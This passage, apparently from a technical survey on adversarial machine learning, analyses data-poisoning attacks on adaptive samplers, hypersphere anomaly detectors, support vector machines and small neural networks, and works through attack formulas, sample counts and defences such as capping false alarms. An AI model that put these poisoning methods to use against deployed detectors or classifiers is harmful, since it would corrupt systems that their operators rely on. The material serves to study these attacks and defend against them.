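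Take one set $R$ of possible items, say all requests longer than 110 characters, and compare its share of the kept items with its share of the stream. If the attacker had written the stream in advance, the number of items from $R$ would be fixed, the number kept would follow a binomial distribution, and the Chernoff bound for independent variables would apply. Here, the number she sends depends on which earlier items the learner kept. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev instead follow the quantity

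$$Z_i = \frac{\text{items from } R \text{ kept so far}}{np} - \frac{\text{items from } R \text{ sent so far}}{n}.$$

An item outside $R$ leaves it unchanged. An item from $R$ lowers it by $1/n$ and, if the learner keeps the item, also raises it by $1/(np)$. Since the learner keeps the item with probability $p$, the expected change is zero no matter when the attacker chooses to send items from $R$.

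Azuma–Hoeffding is too crude for the last step of the proof because it uses only the largest possible change, and large changes are rare here. If the learner keeps 1% of a million items, the Azuma–Hoeffding bound on the probability that $Z$ ends more than 0.05 from zero is above 1, and so useless. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev use a martingale inequality that also accounts for the variance, which shows that this probability is below 1 in 30,000.

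They prove a similar result for reservoir sampling, which keeps a sample of constant size $k$. The first $k$ items all enter the sample, and each later item $i$ enters with probability $k/i$ and replaces a random stored item. For a single set $R$ chosen beforehand, $k = 2\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to keep $R$'s share of the sample within $\varepsilon$ of its share of the stream with probability $1 - \delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 4,240 items. The learner needs this many, up to a constant factor, even when the attacker writes her stream in advance, so seeing the sample helps the attacker very little against a single set chosen beforehand.

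### The bisection attack

A learner chooses its rule after it has seen the data, so its sample must represent the stream for every rule it might choose. Here the attacker can gain a great deal. In Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's bisection attack, she sends numbers between 0 and 1 and maintains a working range. She always sends its midpoint. If the learner keeps the number, she continues in the upper half, and if not, in the lower half. The first four steps might go as follows:

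| Step | Working range | Number sent | Does the learner keep it? | Next range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | No | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | No | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.5625 | Yes | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

The learner has kept 0.5 and 0.5625, both below the numbers it dropped, 0.625 and 0.75. This stays true because every later number lies above everything kept so far and below everything dropped so far. If the learner keeps 100 out of 10,000 numbers, they are the 100 smallest. The median of its sample is about the 50th smallest number in the stream, when it should be about the 5,000th. If the learner uses reservoir sampling, the kept numbers aren't always the very smallest, but with high probability they all come from a small group of the smallest numbers in the stream.

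The learner's coin flips were fair, and its sample would probably have been accurate for any one threshold chosen beforehand. But the attack creates a threshold for which the sample is inaccurate, and the position of that threshold depends on the coin flips.

If the attacker halves the range at each step, she runs out of 64-bit whole numbers after 64 steps. When the learner keeps few items, she can continue for longer by sending numbers near the top of the range. At a sampling rate of 1%, she would send a number 99% of the way up, so that she loses only 1% of the range if the learner drops it, as it usually does. The 64 bits then last for roughly 800 steps on average. The size of the number range still limits her, and Ben-Eliezer and Yogev consider the attack theoretical for this reason.

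They also prove that a large enough sample defeats every such attack. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the family of sets that the sample must represent, a reservoir of

$$k = \frac{2\bigl(\ln|\mathcal{R}| + \ln(2/\delta)\bigr)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

items is enough. For all thresholds on 32-bit whole numbers, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before, this comes to about 22,000 items.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

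The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a family of sets is. It is the size of the largest group of points such that, for every choice of which points to include, some set in the family includes exactly those. Thresholds, sets of the form "all numbers up to $b$", have VC dimension 1. They can include or exclude a single point, but given two points they can't include the larger without the smaller. A large enough i.i.d. sample represents every set in the family at once if and only if the VC dimension is finite. The required size is proportional to $(\mathrm{VC} + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$.

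The bisection attack succeeds against thresholds, so a finite VC dimension isn't enough to guarantee a representative sample when the attacker sees the sample. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, show that the Littlestone dimension must be finite instead. This dimension is defined using binary trees with a point at each branching. The answers "in the set" and "not in the set" lead to different branches, so the next point can depend on the previous answers. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree in which every path of answers is correct for some set in the family.

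Three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any of the eight sets $\{\}, \{1\}, \{1,2\}, \dots, \{1, \dots, 7\}$. The first is whether the set contains 4. The second is about 6 if it does and 2 if it doesn't, and the third is about 1, 3, 5 or 7, depending on the earlier answers. All eight sequences of answers are possible, so the Littlestone dimension is 3, while the VC dimension is still 1. With $N$ thresholds the Littlestone dimension is $\log_2 N$, rounded down, and with thresholds on all real numbers it is infinite. The questions form a binary search tree, and the bisection attack moves through such a tree with the learner's coin flips as the answers. The VC dimension uses points that are all fixed in advance, as in a prepared attack, while the Littlestone dimension allows each point to depend on what came before, as in a sequential attack.

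Alon and colleagues prove that a sample whose size does not grow with the stream can represent every set in a family $\mathcal{R}$ against an adaptive attacker exactly when the family's Littlestone dimension $d$ is finite. A sample size proportional to $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. This improves on the earlier bound because $d$ is never larger than $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ and can be much smaller. For example, the family of all single-item sets, which a learner needs to find unusually frequent items, is infinite if there are infinitely many possible items. Its Littlestone dimension is still only 1, because knowing one item in the set identifies the set.

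Many ordinary classifiers have infinite Littlestone dimension. For example, linear classifiers on $k$ real-valued features have VC dimension $k + 1$, but they act as thresholds along any straight line, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite. Limited numerical precision makes it finite. For a linear rule on 256 features with 32-bit weights, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's formula gives a sufficient reservoir size of about 4.6 million items at the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, though a smaller reservoir might well be enough.

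These theorems guarantee that the kept sample resembles the stream, including the attacker's contributions. If she wrote a fifth of the stream, about a fifth of a representative sample comes from her. A low Littlestone dimension therefore protects the sampling step but doesn't prevent poisoning. That protection doesn't apply to a learner that keeps everything it receives, because such a learner doesn't sample.

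The guarantees also require random choices that the attacker can't predict. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, illustrate this with a method for estimating the sum of squares of a long list of numbers. The method multiplies each number by a random sign assigned to its position, adds the results, and squares the total. The estimate is correct on average if the signs are independent of the data. But if the list has 100 entries, each either 1 or −1, and they all match the random signs, the true sum of squares is 100 and the estimate is 10,000.

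### Drift, shift and fading dependence

Data can fail to be i.i.d. for many reasons other than an attack. In concept drift, the data change over time, as when people start writing emails about new subjects. In covariate shift, the training and test data have different mixes of inputs but the same relation between inputs and labels. A mixing process produces samples that depend on each other less the further apart they are in time, such as minute-by-minute traffic volumes. The table compares these with the two kinds of attack.

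| Source of the data | Independent? | Identically distributed? | Does changing the learner's stored data change the next sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-distribution attack | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sequential attack | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Concept drift | Possibly | No | No |
| Covariate shift | Yes | Within each of the two data sets | No |
| Stationary mixing process | No | Yes | No |

Biggio and colleagues allow for drift in their model by letting the clean distribution vary with time and making the attack distribution at each time a function of it. This could describe a spammer who imitates current legitimate mail. Her samples depend only on the date and the general character of the mail, so she would send the same spam even if the filter had collected different messages from the same period. Biggio and colleagues also note that drift evaluations measure how quickly a classifier recovers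 after a change, while security evaluations are meant to identify the most relevant threats before deployment.

A "yes" in the last column doesn't prove malice, because feedback can also undermine the independence assumption. Woodruff and Zhou point out that a recommendation system learns from what its users watch, and what they watch depends on what it recommended.

Mixing processes allow observations to depend on the past, as they do in a sequential attack, but only if the dependence fades with distance. Suppose each observation has correlation 0.5 with the next, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on. The variance of an average is then about three times what it would be under independence, so 2,500 observations give about the same precision as 830 independent ones. The theory still holds but needs larger samples. In the example with the 100 clean numbers, the correlation between attack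 samples is 1 no matter how far apart they are, so the theory doesn't apply.

Other learners gradually forget their starting point. In Kloft and Laskov's first model, which has a memory of fixed size $n$, each arrival multiplies the expected influence of the starting centre by $1 - (1-\nu)/n$, where $\nu$ is the attacker's share of the traffic. If the memory holds 100 points and the attacker sends 5% of the traffic, that influence halves after about 73 arrivals. The attacker's samples could then satisfy a mixing condition, so persistent dependence can't be the general reason this theory doesn't fit.

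Kloft and Laskov's objection that such theories assume a random process still applies. They also raise it against theories of differing training and test distributions. A mixing theorem describes how a learner is likely to perform on data from a given random process, but the attacker chooses the process after studying the learner. Knowing how fast the dependence fades doesn't tell the analyst in which direction the attacker will push, or how far she can get before it fades. Kloft and Laskov therefore specify the learner and the attacker's limits exactly, work out her best attack, and bound what she can gain from it.

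## A case solved exactly: shifting the centre of an anomaly detector

The detector that Kloft and Laskov analyse stores the mean $c$ of its training points and a radius $r$. It accepts a new point $x$ if $x$ lies in the ball $\|x - c\| \le r$ and raises an alarm otherwise. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (2019), Joseph, Nelson and colleagues trace interest in this model to work on virus and intrusion detection, where designers liked such detectors because they are easy to train and give an intuitive picture of normal data. In 2006, Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph published the first analysis of an attack on this kind of detector.

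The detector updates its centre after every point it accepts and ignores the points it rejects. Its radius stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov consider a fixed radius realistic because operators usually set it by hand after looking at the alarms, and a radius that adapted to the data would give the attacker a second parameter to poison.

### The attacker's best step

The attacker has a harmful request $A$ that lies outside the ball. The unit vector from the original centre towards it is $a = (A - c_0)/\|A - c_0\|$, and her progress after $i$ attack samples, measured in radii, is

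$$s_i = \frac{(c_i - c_0)\cdot a}{r}.$$

If the centre moves straight towards $A$, the detector accepts $A$ once $s_i$ reaches $\|A - c_0\|/r - 1$. A target three radii from the original centre therefore requires a shift of two radii.

Suppose first that the detector keeps all its data, that it starts with $n$ clean points, and that nobody but the attacker sends anything. Her next sample moves the mean to

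$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \frac{x_{i+1} - c_i}{n + i + 1}.$$

The detector accepts the sample only if $x_{i+1} = c_i + b$ for some $b$ no longer than $r$. The shift then grows by $(b \cdot a)/\bigl(r(n+i+1)\bigr)$. Since $b \cdot a$ can't exceed $r$, and equals $r$ only when $b = ra$, her best choice is

$$x_{i+1} = c_i + r a,$$

the point on the edge of the current ball that faces the target. The attack on 100 clean numbers in the previous section, where each sample was the current centre plus 1, was this attack with $r = 1$.

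This greedy attack is, in this case, also the best attack over any number of steps. The divisor $n+i+1$ depends on how many samples the attacker has sent but not on where she put them, so a large gain now never reduces what she can gain later. Against other online learners, it sometimes does reduce later gains, and planning ahead then works better than the greedy attack.

### Remembering everything and forgetting

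With the greedy attack, each sample adds $1/(n+i+1)$ to the shift, so

$$s_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

The inequality holds because $1/(n+k)$ is smaller than the area under the curve $1/u$ between $n+k-1$ and $n+k$. It implies that shifting the centre by $s$ radii takes at least $n(e^s - 1)$ attack samples. For $n = 1{,}000$, that is about 6,389 samples for two radii and about 147,000 for five. Nelson and Joseph had already found this exponential growth, which Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, call surprisingly optimistic.

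The attacker's difficulty comes entirely from the weight of the old data, and legitimate changes in traffic meet the same resistance. A detector that has averaged a million requests will hardly notice that the web server got a new application last week. Kloft and Laskov therefore study detectors with a window of fixed size $n$. Under the average-out rule, where the detector subtracts a share of the current centre, the update is $c_{i+1} = c_i + (x_{i+1} - c_i)/n$. The best sample is the same as before, each one now adds exactly $1/n$, and

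$$s_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

Moving the centre by two radii takes 2,000 samples instead of 6,389, and moving it by five takes 5,000 instead of 147,000. Dropping a random stored point gives the same result on average, because its expected value is the centre.

Kloft and Laskov say that the rule of dropping the oldest point can be handled in a similar way, since the attacker knows in advance which point will go. This rule makes the detector easier to move than average-out does. While the oldest points are clean, each new sample replaces a point near $c_0$ rather than one near the current centre, so when the centre has moved $s$ radii, the next sample moves it another $(1 + s)/n$ radii. After $n$ samples the shift is about 1.7 radii, and the detector starts dropping the attacker's own earlier samples. With $n = 1{,}000$ the shift reaches two radii after roughly 1,160 samples. The centre eventually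 settles into a speed of two radii per window, twice the speed under average-out. This calculation treats the clean points as if each lay exactly at $c_0$, which is accurate enough for a large window. Unfortunately, a plain sliding window is probably the first design an engineer would try.

### What following the centre is worth

Comparing this attacker with one who computes a single point and repeats it shows how much of this depends on computing each sample from the current centre. Kloft and Laskov don't make the comparison, but it follows from their update rules. The best point to repeat is on the edge of the original ball, at $c_0 + ra$, because the detector would initially reject anything further out.

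If the detector keeps all its data, adding $i$ copies of the point $c_0 + ra$ to $n$ points with mean $c_0$ moves the mean by $i/(n+i)$ radii. Under average-out, each copy moves the centre $1/n$ of the remaining distance to that point, so the shift after $i$ copies is $1 - (1 - 1/n)^i$ radii. Both shifts are always less than one radius. The table gives the shift in radii for $n = 1{,}000$, with no clean traffic during the attack.

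| Attack samples | All data kept, sequential | All data kept, fixed point | Average-out, sequential | Average-out, fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| 5,000 | 1.79 | 0.83 | 5.00 | 0.99 |

The two attackers do almost equally well over short distances, because the original edge is still close to the current edge and a sample placed at either one shifts the centre by nearly the same amount. No number of samples at the fixed point can move the centre more than one radius, but the sequential attacker can move it any distance by adding enough samples.

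A detector that retrains only now and then falls between these cases. Suppose it keeps all its data and recomputes the centre $T$ times during the attack. Between two retrainings the ball stands still, and the attacker can do no better than send a batch of samples to one point on its edge. A batch that enlarges the training set from $N$ to $N'$ points moves the centre by $1 - N/N'$ radii. She does best if she enlarges the set by the same factor each time, since a bigger early batch would add weight that later batches have to move. With $m$ attack samples in total, the shift is then

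$$s = T\left(1 - \left(\frac{n}{n+m}\right)^{1/T}\right).$$

With $T = 1$ this is the fixed-point attack. With four retrainings and 1,000 clean points, the attacker can shift the centre by two radii if she doubles the training set each time, to 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, which takes 15,000 attack samples. With only two retrainings she can't shift it that far, because each one moves the centre by less than a radius. As $T$ grows, the formula approaches $\ln(1 + m/n)$, the limit for a detector that updates after every sample.

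As long as the sequential attacker is the only sender, she can prepare her list in advance without losing anything, just as she can against the web filter. Under average-out, the list is $c_0 + ra$, $c_0 + (1 + 1/n)\,ra$, $c_0 + (1 + 2/n)\,ra$, and so on.

### Dropping the nearest neighbour

The nearest-out rule replaces the stored point most similar to the new one. This seems likely to make it resistant to the attack, since similar attack samples should mainly displace one another and leave the varied clean data alone. The attacker's gain in one step is $(x - x_{\text{old}})\cdot a/(rn)$, where $x_{\text{old}}$ is the point she replaces. She therefore wants to place $x$ as far beyond $x_{\text{old}}$ in the direction $a$ as she can while $x_{\text{old}}$ is still the stored point nearest to $x$.

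Kloft and Laskov tested this on artificial data. They drew 100 points from a bell-shaped distribution, set the radius so that the detector would reject about one clean point in a thousand, and ran 500 greedy steps in a random direction. They used between 2 and 100 dimensions, with ten runs for each setting. The shift grew linearly in every case, and faster in higher dimensions. In two dimensions, the attack progressed about as slowly as it does against a detector that keeps all its data. In 100 dimensions, the detector was even less secure than one using average-out.

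Their rough explanation divides the ball of radius $r$ into $n$ equal cells, one around each stored point. If $n$ small balls together have the volume of the large one, each has radius $r\,n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. With 100 points, that is a tenth of the large radius in two dimensions, three quarters of it in 16, and 95% in 100. In high dimensions, a sample can therefore be far from the point it replaces and still be that point's nearest neighbour. The argument doesn't explain how the attack can beat the average-out rate of one radius per window. A likely reason is that average-out always subtracts the centre, whereas nearest-out lets the attacker remove a point on the far side of the centre from the target. Extra dimensions stop helping her once they outnumber the stored points, because an optimal sample always lies in the span of the stored points and the target direction.

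Here too, the greedy choice can hurt the attacker later. If the ball moves so far that no acceptable sample would be nearest to some stored point, she can never remove that point, and it holds the centre back for the rest of the attack. Kloft and Laskov's attacker therefore watches for points that are about to become impossible to remove and replaces them first, even when another replacement would move the centre further right away.

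### Clean traffic pulls the centre back

So far the attacker has sent every point. In Kloft and Laskov's first model with clean traffic, she sends only a share $\nu$ of the arrivals, and the detector accepts every clean point. The clean points have mean $c_0$, and the detector uses average-out.

Each arrival moves the centre by $1/n$ of its distance from the new point. The attacker's sample is always one radius ahead, and a clean point is on average $s$ radii behind, where $s$ is the current shift. The expected change per arrival is therefore

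$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\nu - (1-\nu)s\bigr),$$

which is zero when $s = \nu/(1-\nu)$. Starting from zero, the expected shift after $i$ arrivals of either kind is

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i] = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^i\right),$$

so it approaches that value from below and never exceeds it. Clean traffic turns an attack without limit into one with a fixed ceiling. Kloft and Laskov checked the formula by simulation with $\nu = 0.05$, a window of 100,000 and half a million arrivals, and the average of ten runs followed the predicted curve closely.

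Once the centre has moved $s$ radii, the attacker who repeats $c_0 + ra$ places her points only $1 - s$ radii ahead of it. Her push balances the pull of the clean traffic when $\nu(1-s) = (1-\nu)s$, which gives $s = \nu$. (This ignores the rare occasions when chance moves the centre away from the target and the detector rejects her point.) If she follows the centre instead, she moves it $1/(1-\nu)$ times as far. With 5% of the traffic she moves it 0.053 radii instead of 0.05, a small gain, but with half the traffic she moves it a full radius instead of half.

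Since clean arrivals are random, the attacker can no longer predict the centre exactly, but a prepared list keeps most of its value in a large window because the random movements mostly cancel. Take $\nu = 0.5$, a window of 1,000, and two-dimensional clean points spread evenly over a disc of radius $r$. Suppose the attacker computes the centre's expected path beforehand and aims every sample a tenth of a radius inside the predicted edge. The centre then settles around 0.9 radii and varies by only about 0.02, so the detector would seldom reject her samples. She needs to know her share and the pace of the traffic, but not the detector's actual state. This list recovers about four fifths of the half-radius gap between the fixed-point attacker and the responsive one.

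### When the attack fails

The ceiling on the centre's movement also tells a defender which targets are out of reach. The detector accepts $A$ only if the centre comes within $r$ of it, and the expected centre moves at most $r\nu/(1-\nu)$ from $c_0$. In expectation the attack therefore fails if

$$\|A - c_0\| > r + \frac{r\nu}{1-\nu} = \frac{r}{1-\nu}.$$

Kloft and Laskov print a different condition, that the attack fails if $\|A - c_0\| < \nu/(1-\nu)$, with distances scaled so that $r = 1$. The inequality appears to be the wrong way round, since it would make the closest targets the safest, and it leaves out the radius of the ball itself. Their later calculations agree with the corrected version. If $A$ lies $g$ radii beyond the edge of the original ball, the smallest share with which the attacker can succeed is

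$$\nu_{\text{crit}} = \frac{g}{1+g}.$$

They add that below this share the attack fails "even with infinite effort". That is true of the expected centre, but the attacker needs the real centre to be close enough only once. With 5% attack traffic and the same evenly spread clean points, the centre of a window of $n$ points varies around its expected position with a standard deviation of about $0.39/\sqrt{n}$ radii. In a window of 100, this is 0.039 radii, so a target a tenth of a radius outside the ball would need a deviation of only 1.2 standard deviations, which would occur within a few hundred arrivals. In a window of 100,000, the standard deviation is 0.0012 radii and the same target is practically out of reach. Kloft and Laskov prove that the variance vanishes as the window and the number of arrivals grow, so their guarantee applies to large windows.

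### Capping false alarms

If the detector also rejects clean points outside its ball, it loses mostly those that would have pulled the centre back hardest. Suppose, in one dimension, that the clean points are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the radius is 1. When the centre is at $s$, the detector rejects a share $s/2$ of the clean points, and the ones it accepts pull the centre back by an average of $s(2-s)/(4n)$ per clean arrival. This pull peaks at $1/(4n)$, when $s = 1$. The attacker, who sends a share $\nu$ of the traffic, pushes the centre forward by an average of $\nu/n$ per arrival. If $\nu$ is greater than $(1-\nu)/4$, which means more than a fifth of the traffic, the clean points can't stop the centre. Once it has moved two radii, the detector rejects all clean traffic and trains only on the attacker's samples. If the detector accepted every clean point, an attacker with just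 over a fifth of the traffic could move the centre only about a quarter of a radius.

The attack is noisy, however. By the time the centre has moved half a radius in this example, the detector is rejecting a quarter of all clean traffic. Kloft and Laskov's safeguard uses this. If the probability of rejecting a clean point exceeds a cap $\alpha$, the detector discards its current centre and returns to $c_0$. They prove that the expected shift then satisfies

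$$\mathbb{E}[s_i] \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

Rejecting clean points has two effects, which is why $\alpha$ enters in two places. A rejected clean point no longer pulls the centre back, which weakens the total pull by a factor of at most $1 - \alpha$. The remaining clean points are lopsided in the attacker's favour, which adds at most $\alpha$ to her push for each clean arrival. With $\nu = 0.05$ and a cap of 0.5%, the bound is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 when $\alpha = 0$. The proof assumes that clean points all start inside the ball and are distributed symmetrically around $c_0$ along the line to the target. Without that symmetry, returning to $c_0$ could itself favour the attacker.

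In the one-dimensional example, the cap would limit the shift more tightly than the bound suggests, since a false-alarm rate of 0.5% corresponds to a shift of 0.01. But choosing $\alpha$ is a compromise, because ordinary variation would exceed a very low cap and keep online updates switched off almost permanently, while a high cap would let an attack pass unnoticed. An attacker who only wants to stop the detector from adapting might trigger the safeguard on purpose.

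### Experiments on web traffic

To find out whether real data behave like this, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of traffic to a web server at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST. They drew 2,950 requests at random from about 145,000 and treated them as normal. For the attacks, they used 69 instances of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into. They described each request by how often each possible three-byte sequence occurs in it, and scaled the result to a standard length so that long requests didn't look abnormal just for being long. This gives nearly 17 million features, but about 250 combinations of them account for 99% of the variation among 1,000 requests. On clean data, the detector scored 0.987 out of 1 at separating exploits from normal requests with fewer than 1% false alarms.

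In the first experiment, the attacker had full control. The detector held 250 requests and used nearest-out, the hardest rule to attack. Kloft and Laskov took one instance of each exploit and injected samples until the detector accepted that instance. They had to overwrite between 2% and 35% of the window, which is about five requests for the easiest exploit and fewer than ninety for the hardest. The shift again grew linearly, at about half the theoretical rate for average-out.

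They attribute the lower speed to the approximations needed to turn an ideal sample into a real request. The greedy attack selects a point in feature space, but most such points don't correspond to any sequence of bytes. Finding the closest sequence is computationally intractable in general, so they approximated each point by combining pieces of ordinary requests. The theory doesn't account for this obstacle, so it overestimates what the attacker can do.

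The second set of experiments limited the attacker's share of the traffic. With a training set of 1,000 requests, the exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the ball, so the formula above gives critical shares between 5.5% and 15.2%. (The 2012 article summarises these as 5 to 20%, but the shorter paper's 5 to 15% fits the listed values better.) Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks under average-out for the most distant and the closest exploits. For the most distant one, which targets a weakness in Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server, the predicted critical share was 15.2%. The attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. For the closest one, the predicted share was 5.5%, and the attack succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%.

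They also looked for a workable cap on false alarms. They mixed normal requests with attack samples aimed at the IIS exploit, and after each step measured how many of 500 held-out normal requests the detector rejected. From the highest false-alarm rates over 10,000 steps and ten runs, they concluded that a cap of 0.5% would not disturb normal operation.

These distances are so short that the sequential attack could have only a small advantage. Under average-out with a window of 250, reaching the most distant exploit would take 45 sequential samples, compared with 50 if the attacker repeated a single point on the original edge. A sequential attack on a detector that never forgets would also take 50. With clean traffic, the fixed-point attacker would need 17.9% of the arrivals for the most distant exploit, compared with 15.2% for the sequential attacker, and 5.8% compared with 5.5% for the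 closest. The experiments therefore support the formulas and show that poisoning such a detector is practical, but they are weak evidence that dependence between the samples matters much on this kind of data. The large gaps in the table above are for targets a radius or more outside the ball, and none of the 20 exploits was anywhere near that far.

### Bursts and changing traffic

How well a limit on the attacker's share protects the detector depends on how her samples are spread over time. The model treats every arrival as a separate draw, so she sends roughly a share $\nu$ of any long stretch of traffic. A real attacker can instead send her samples in a burst at night, when there is little other traffic. With average-out and a window of 1,000, an uninterrupted burst of 179 samples moves the centre far enough for the most distant exploit, even if those samples make up less than 1% of the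 week's traffic. A defender who relies on the limit therefore has to enforce it over stretches much shorter than the window. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing incoming data for a period such as 24 hours before training on it, to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. If the detector also shuffled the stored requests, a burst at night would mix with the day's clean traffic and the bound would apply again, with $\nu$ as her share of the whole day.

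The model also assumes that the mean of the clean data stays at $c_0$, even though the detector was given a limited window because normal traffic changes. If legitimate requests drift towards the target, they move the centre with them and the attacker needs less than the critical share; if they drift away, she needs more. Returning to $c_0$ after too many false alarms is safe only while $c_0$ still describes normal traffic. If people began to use the server differently, the old centre would itself cause false alarms, and the operator would have to establish a new clean starting point when the attacker may already be sending requests.

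## Choosing attack samples one at a time against a batch classifier

The centre-based detector updates its centre whenever it accepts a sample, so the attacker's best next sample changes too. A support vector machine that trains once on a finished data set has no intermediate updates for her to respond to. Researchers have still computed most attacks on such learners one sample at a time, because computing the samples together is much harder.

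### A training problem inside the attacker's problem

The attacker wants the set of samples that does the most damage once the learner has trained on it:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_m} L(V, \hat\theta) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(D_0 \cup \{x_1,\dots,x_m\}, \theta).$$

$V$ is a validation set of clean samples that the attacker keeps aside to measure the damage, and $L$ is the model's loss on them. The learner minimises $\mathcal{L}$, the training loss plus a regularisation term that penalises large parameters. The attack samples affect $L$ only through the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, so the attacker has to train a model on a candidate set to find out how much damage it does. This is a bilevel problem.

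Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe choosing all the attack samples together as intractable to solve exactly. This holds even for linear classifiers, which are easy to train, because the damage has many local peaks as a function of the attack samples. There are also many values to choose. In their spam experiment, the attacker adds 124 emails to a training set of 4,137, an increase of 3%. Each email has 5,116 word counts, so the attacker must choose more than 600,000 numbers, and the best value of each may depend on all the others.

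An attacker who adds one message, retrains and repeats only has to choose 5,116 numbers at a time. One extra message usually changes the model only a little, so she can often compute the new solution from the old one instead of training from scratch. She can also stop whenever the damage is large enough. However, she can't choose a message for its combined effect with later ones.

### Moving one sample against a support vector machine

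A support vector machine separates two classes, labelled 1 and −1, by the sign of

$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b,$$

where the kernel $K$ measures how similar two samples are. Training gives each sample a weight $\alpha_j$ between 0 and a limit $C$. Samples well on the correct side of the boundary get weight 0 and don't influence it. Those exactly on the margin, where $y_j f(x_j) = 1$, usually get a weight in between, and those inside the margin or on the wrong side get $C$.

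In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov start from a copy of a clean sample with its label flipped. They keep the false label and change the features to increase the hinge loss on the validation set, $\sum_k \max(0, 1 - y_k f(x_k))$. The hinge loss works better for a gradual search than the number of errors, which stays constant until a validation sample crosses the boundary.

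To know which way to move the attack sample $x_c$, the attacker must predict how the trained model will react. If $x_c$ moves very slightly, the samples on the margin stay on the margin, and the sum of all $\alpha_j y_j$ stays at zero, as training requires. These conditions form a system of linear equations for the changes in the weights and in $b$. Substituting its solution into the loss gives the gradient

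$$\nabla L = -\alpha_c \sum_k \left( \nabla Q_{kc} + M_k \nabla Q_{sc} \right), \qquad Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j).$$

The sum covers the validation samples with non-zero loss, and $s$ stands for the samples on the margin. The term $\nabla Q_{kc}$ is the attack sample's own effect on validation sample $k$. The other term is the effect of the adjustments elsewhere in the model, with coefficients $M_k$ from the linear system. (The published formula omits the minus sign, which is needed because the loss rises when $y_k f(x_k)$ falls.)

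The prediction holds only as long as each sample stays where it was relative to the margin (on it, inside it or beyond it). The attack therefore takes small steps of fixed length. After each step, it updates the SVM with an incremental algorithm that starts from the previous solution, then computes a new gradient. It stops when the validation loss has almost stopped rising. The whole gradient is multiplied by $\alpha_c$, the attack sample's weight in the SVM, so the attack also stops if the sample moves to a point where this weight is 0.

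Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested the attack on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained linear support vector machines to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0, using 100 training and 500 validation images for each pair. In the runs they show, a single attack sample raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than the mislabelled image it started from. The attack made the image look like a blend of the two digits, for instance by straightening the bottom of a 7 to resemble a 1.

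For larger attacks, they optimised further samples in the same way and averaged the results over several random training sets. The error rose steadily with the share of attack samples but varied a lot between runs, which they attributed to the small data sets. They describe these attacks as "sequential single-point attacks" and leave optimising all the samples at once to future work. The experiments show that optimising samples one at a time does serious damage, but they do not compare this with a joint attack.

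### Learners that never quite finish training

For a general model with $p$ parameters, the same kind of gradient requires a $p \times p$ matrix of second derivatives, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. A network with 450,000 parameters would need a matrix of about 200 billion entries. Some methods avoid building the matrix, but they still assume that training has reached an exact optimum, and developers usually stop training a neural network before that.

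Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, keep the scheme of one sample at a time but compute its gradient differently. They treat training as a fixed number $T$ of gradient steps,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The attack sample influences every step, because it is part of the training data. Starting from the final parameters, the calculation goes back through the steps and adds up how a small change in the sample would have altered each one, and what that would have done to the final loss. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory, so it recovers them by undoing the steps one at a time. The cost is proportional to $T$, which was 200 for a small network and 100 for logistic regression.

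On a spam data set with 100 clean training emails, up to 20 attack samples raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a network with ten hidden neurons to 25%. With ten digit classes and 1,000 training images, 60 attack samples almost doubled the error of logistic regression. Muñoz-González and colleagues also tested a convolutional network, the standard design for images, and found no significant increase in its error after adding ten attack samples to 1,000 images of three digits. The same number raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for randomly flipped labels. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* classes the attack as ineffective against neural networks because it reduced their accuracy by less than 1%. Back-gradient optimisation made it feasible to compute the attack for deep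 networks, but a test with about 1% attack samples is weak evidence of how a larger share would affect them.

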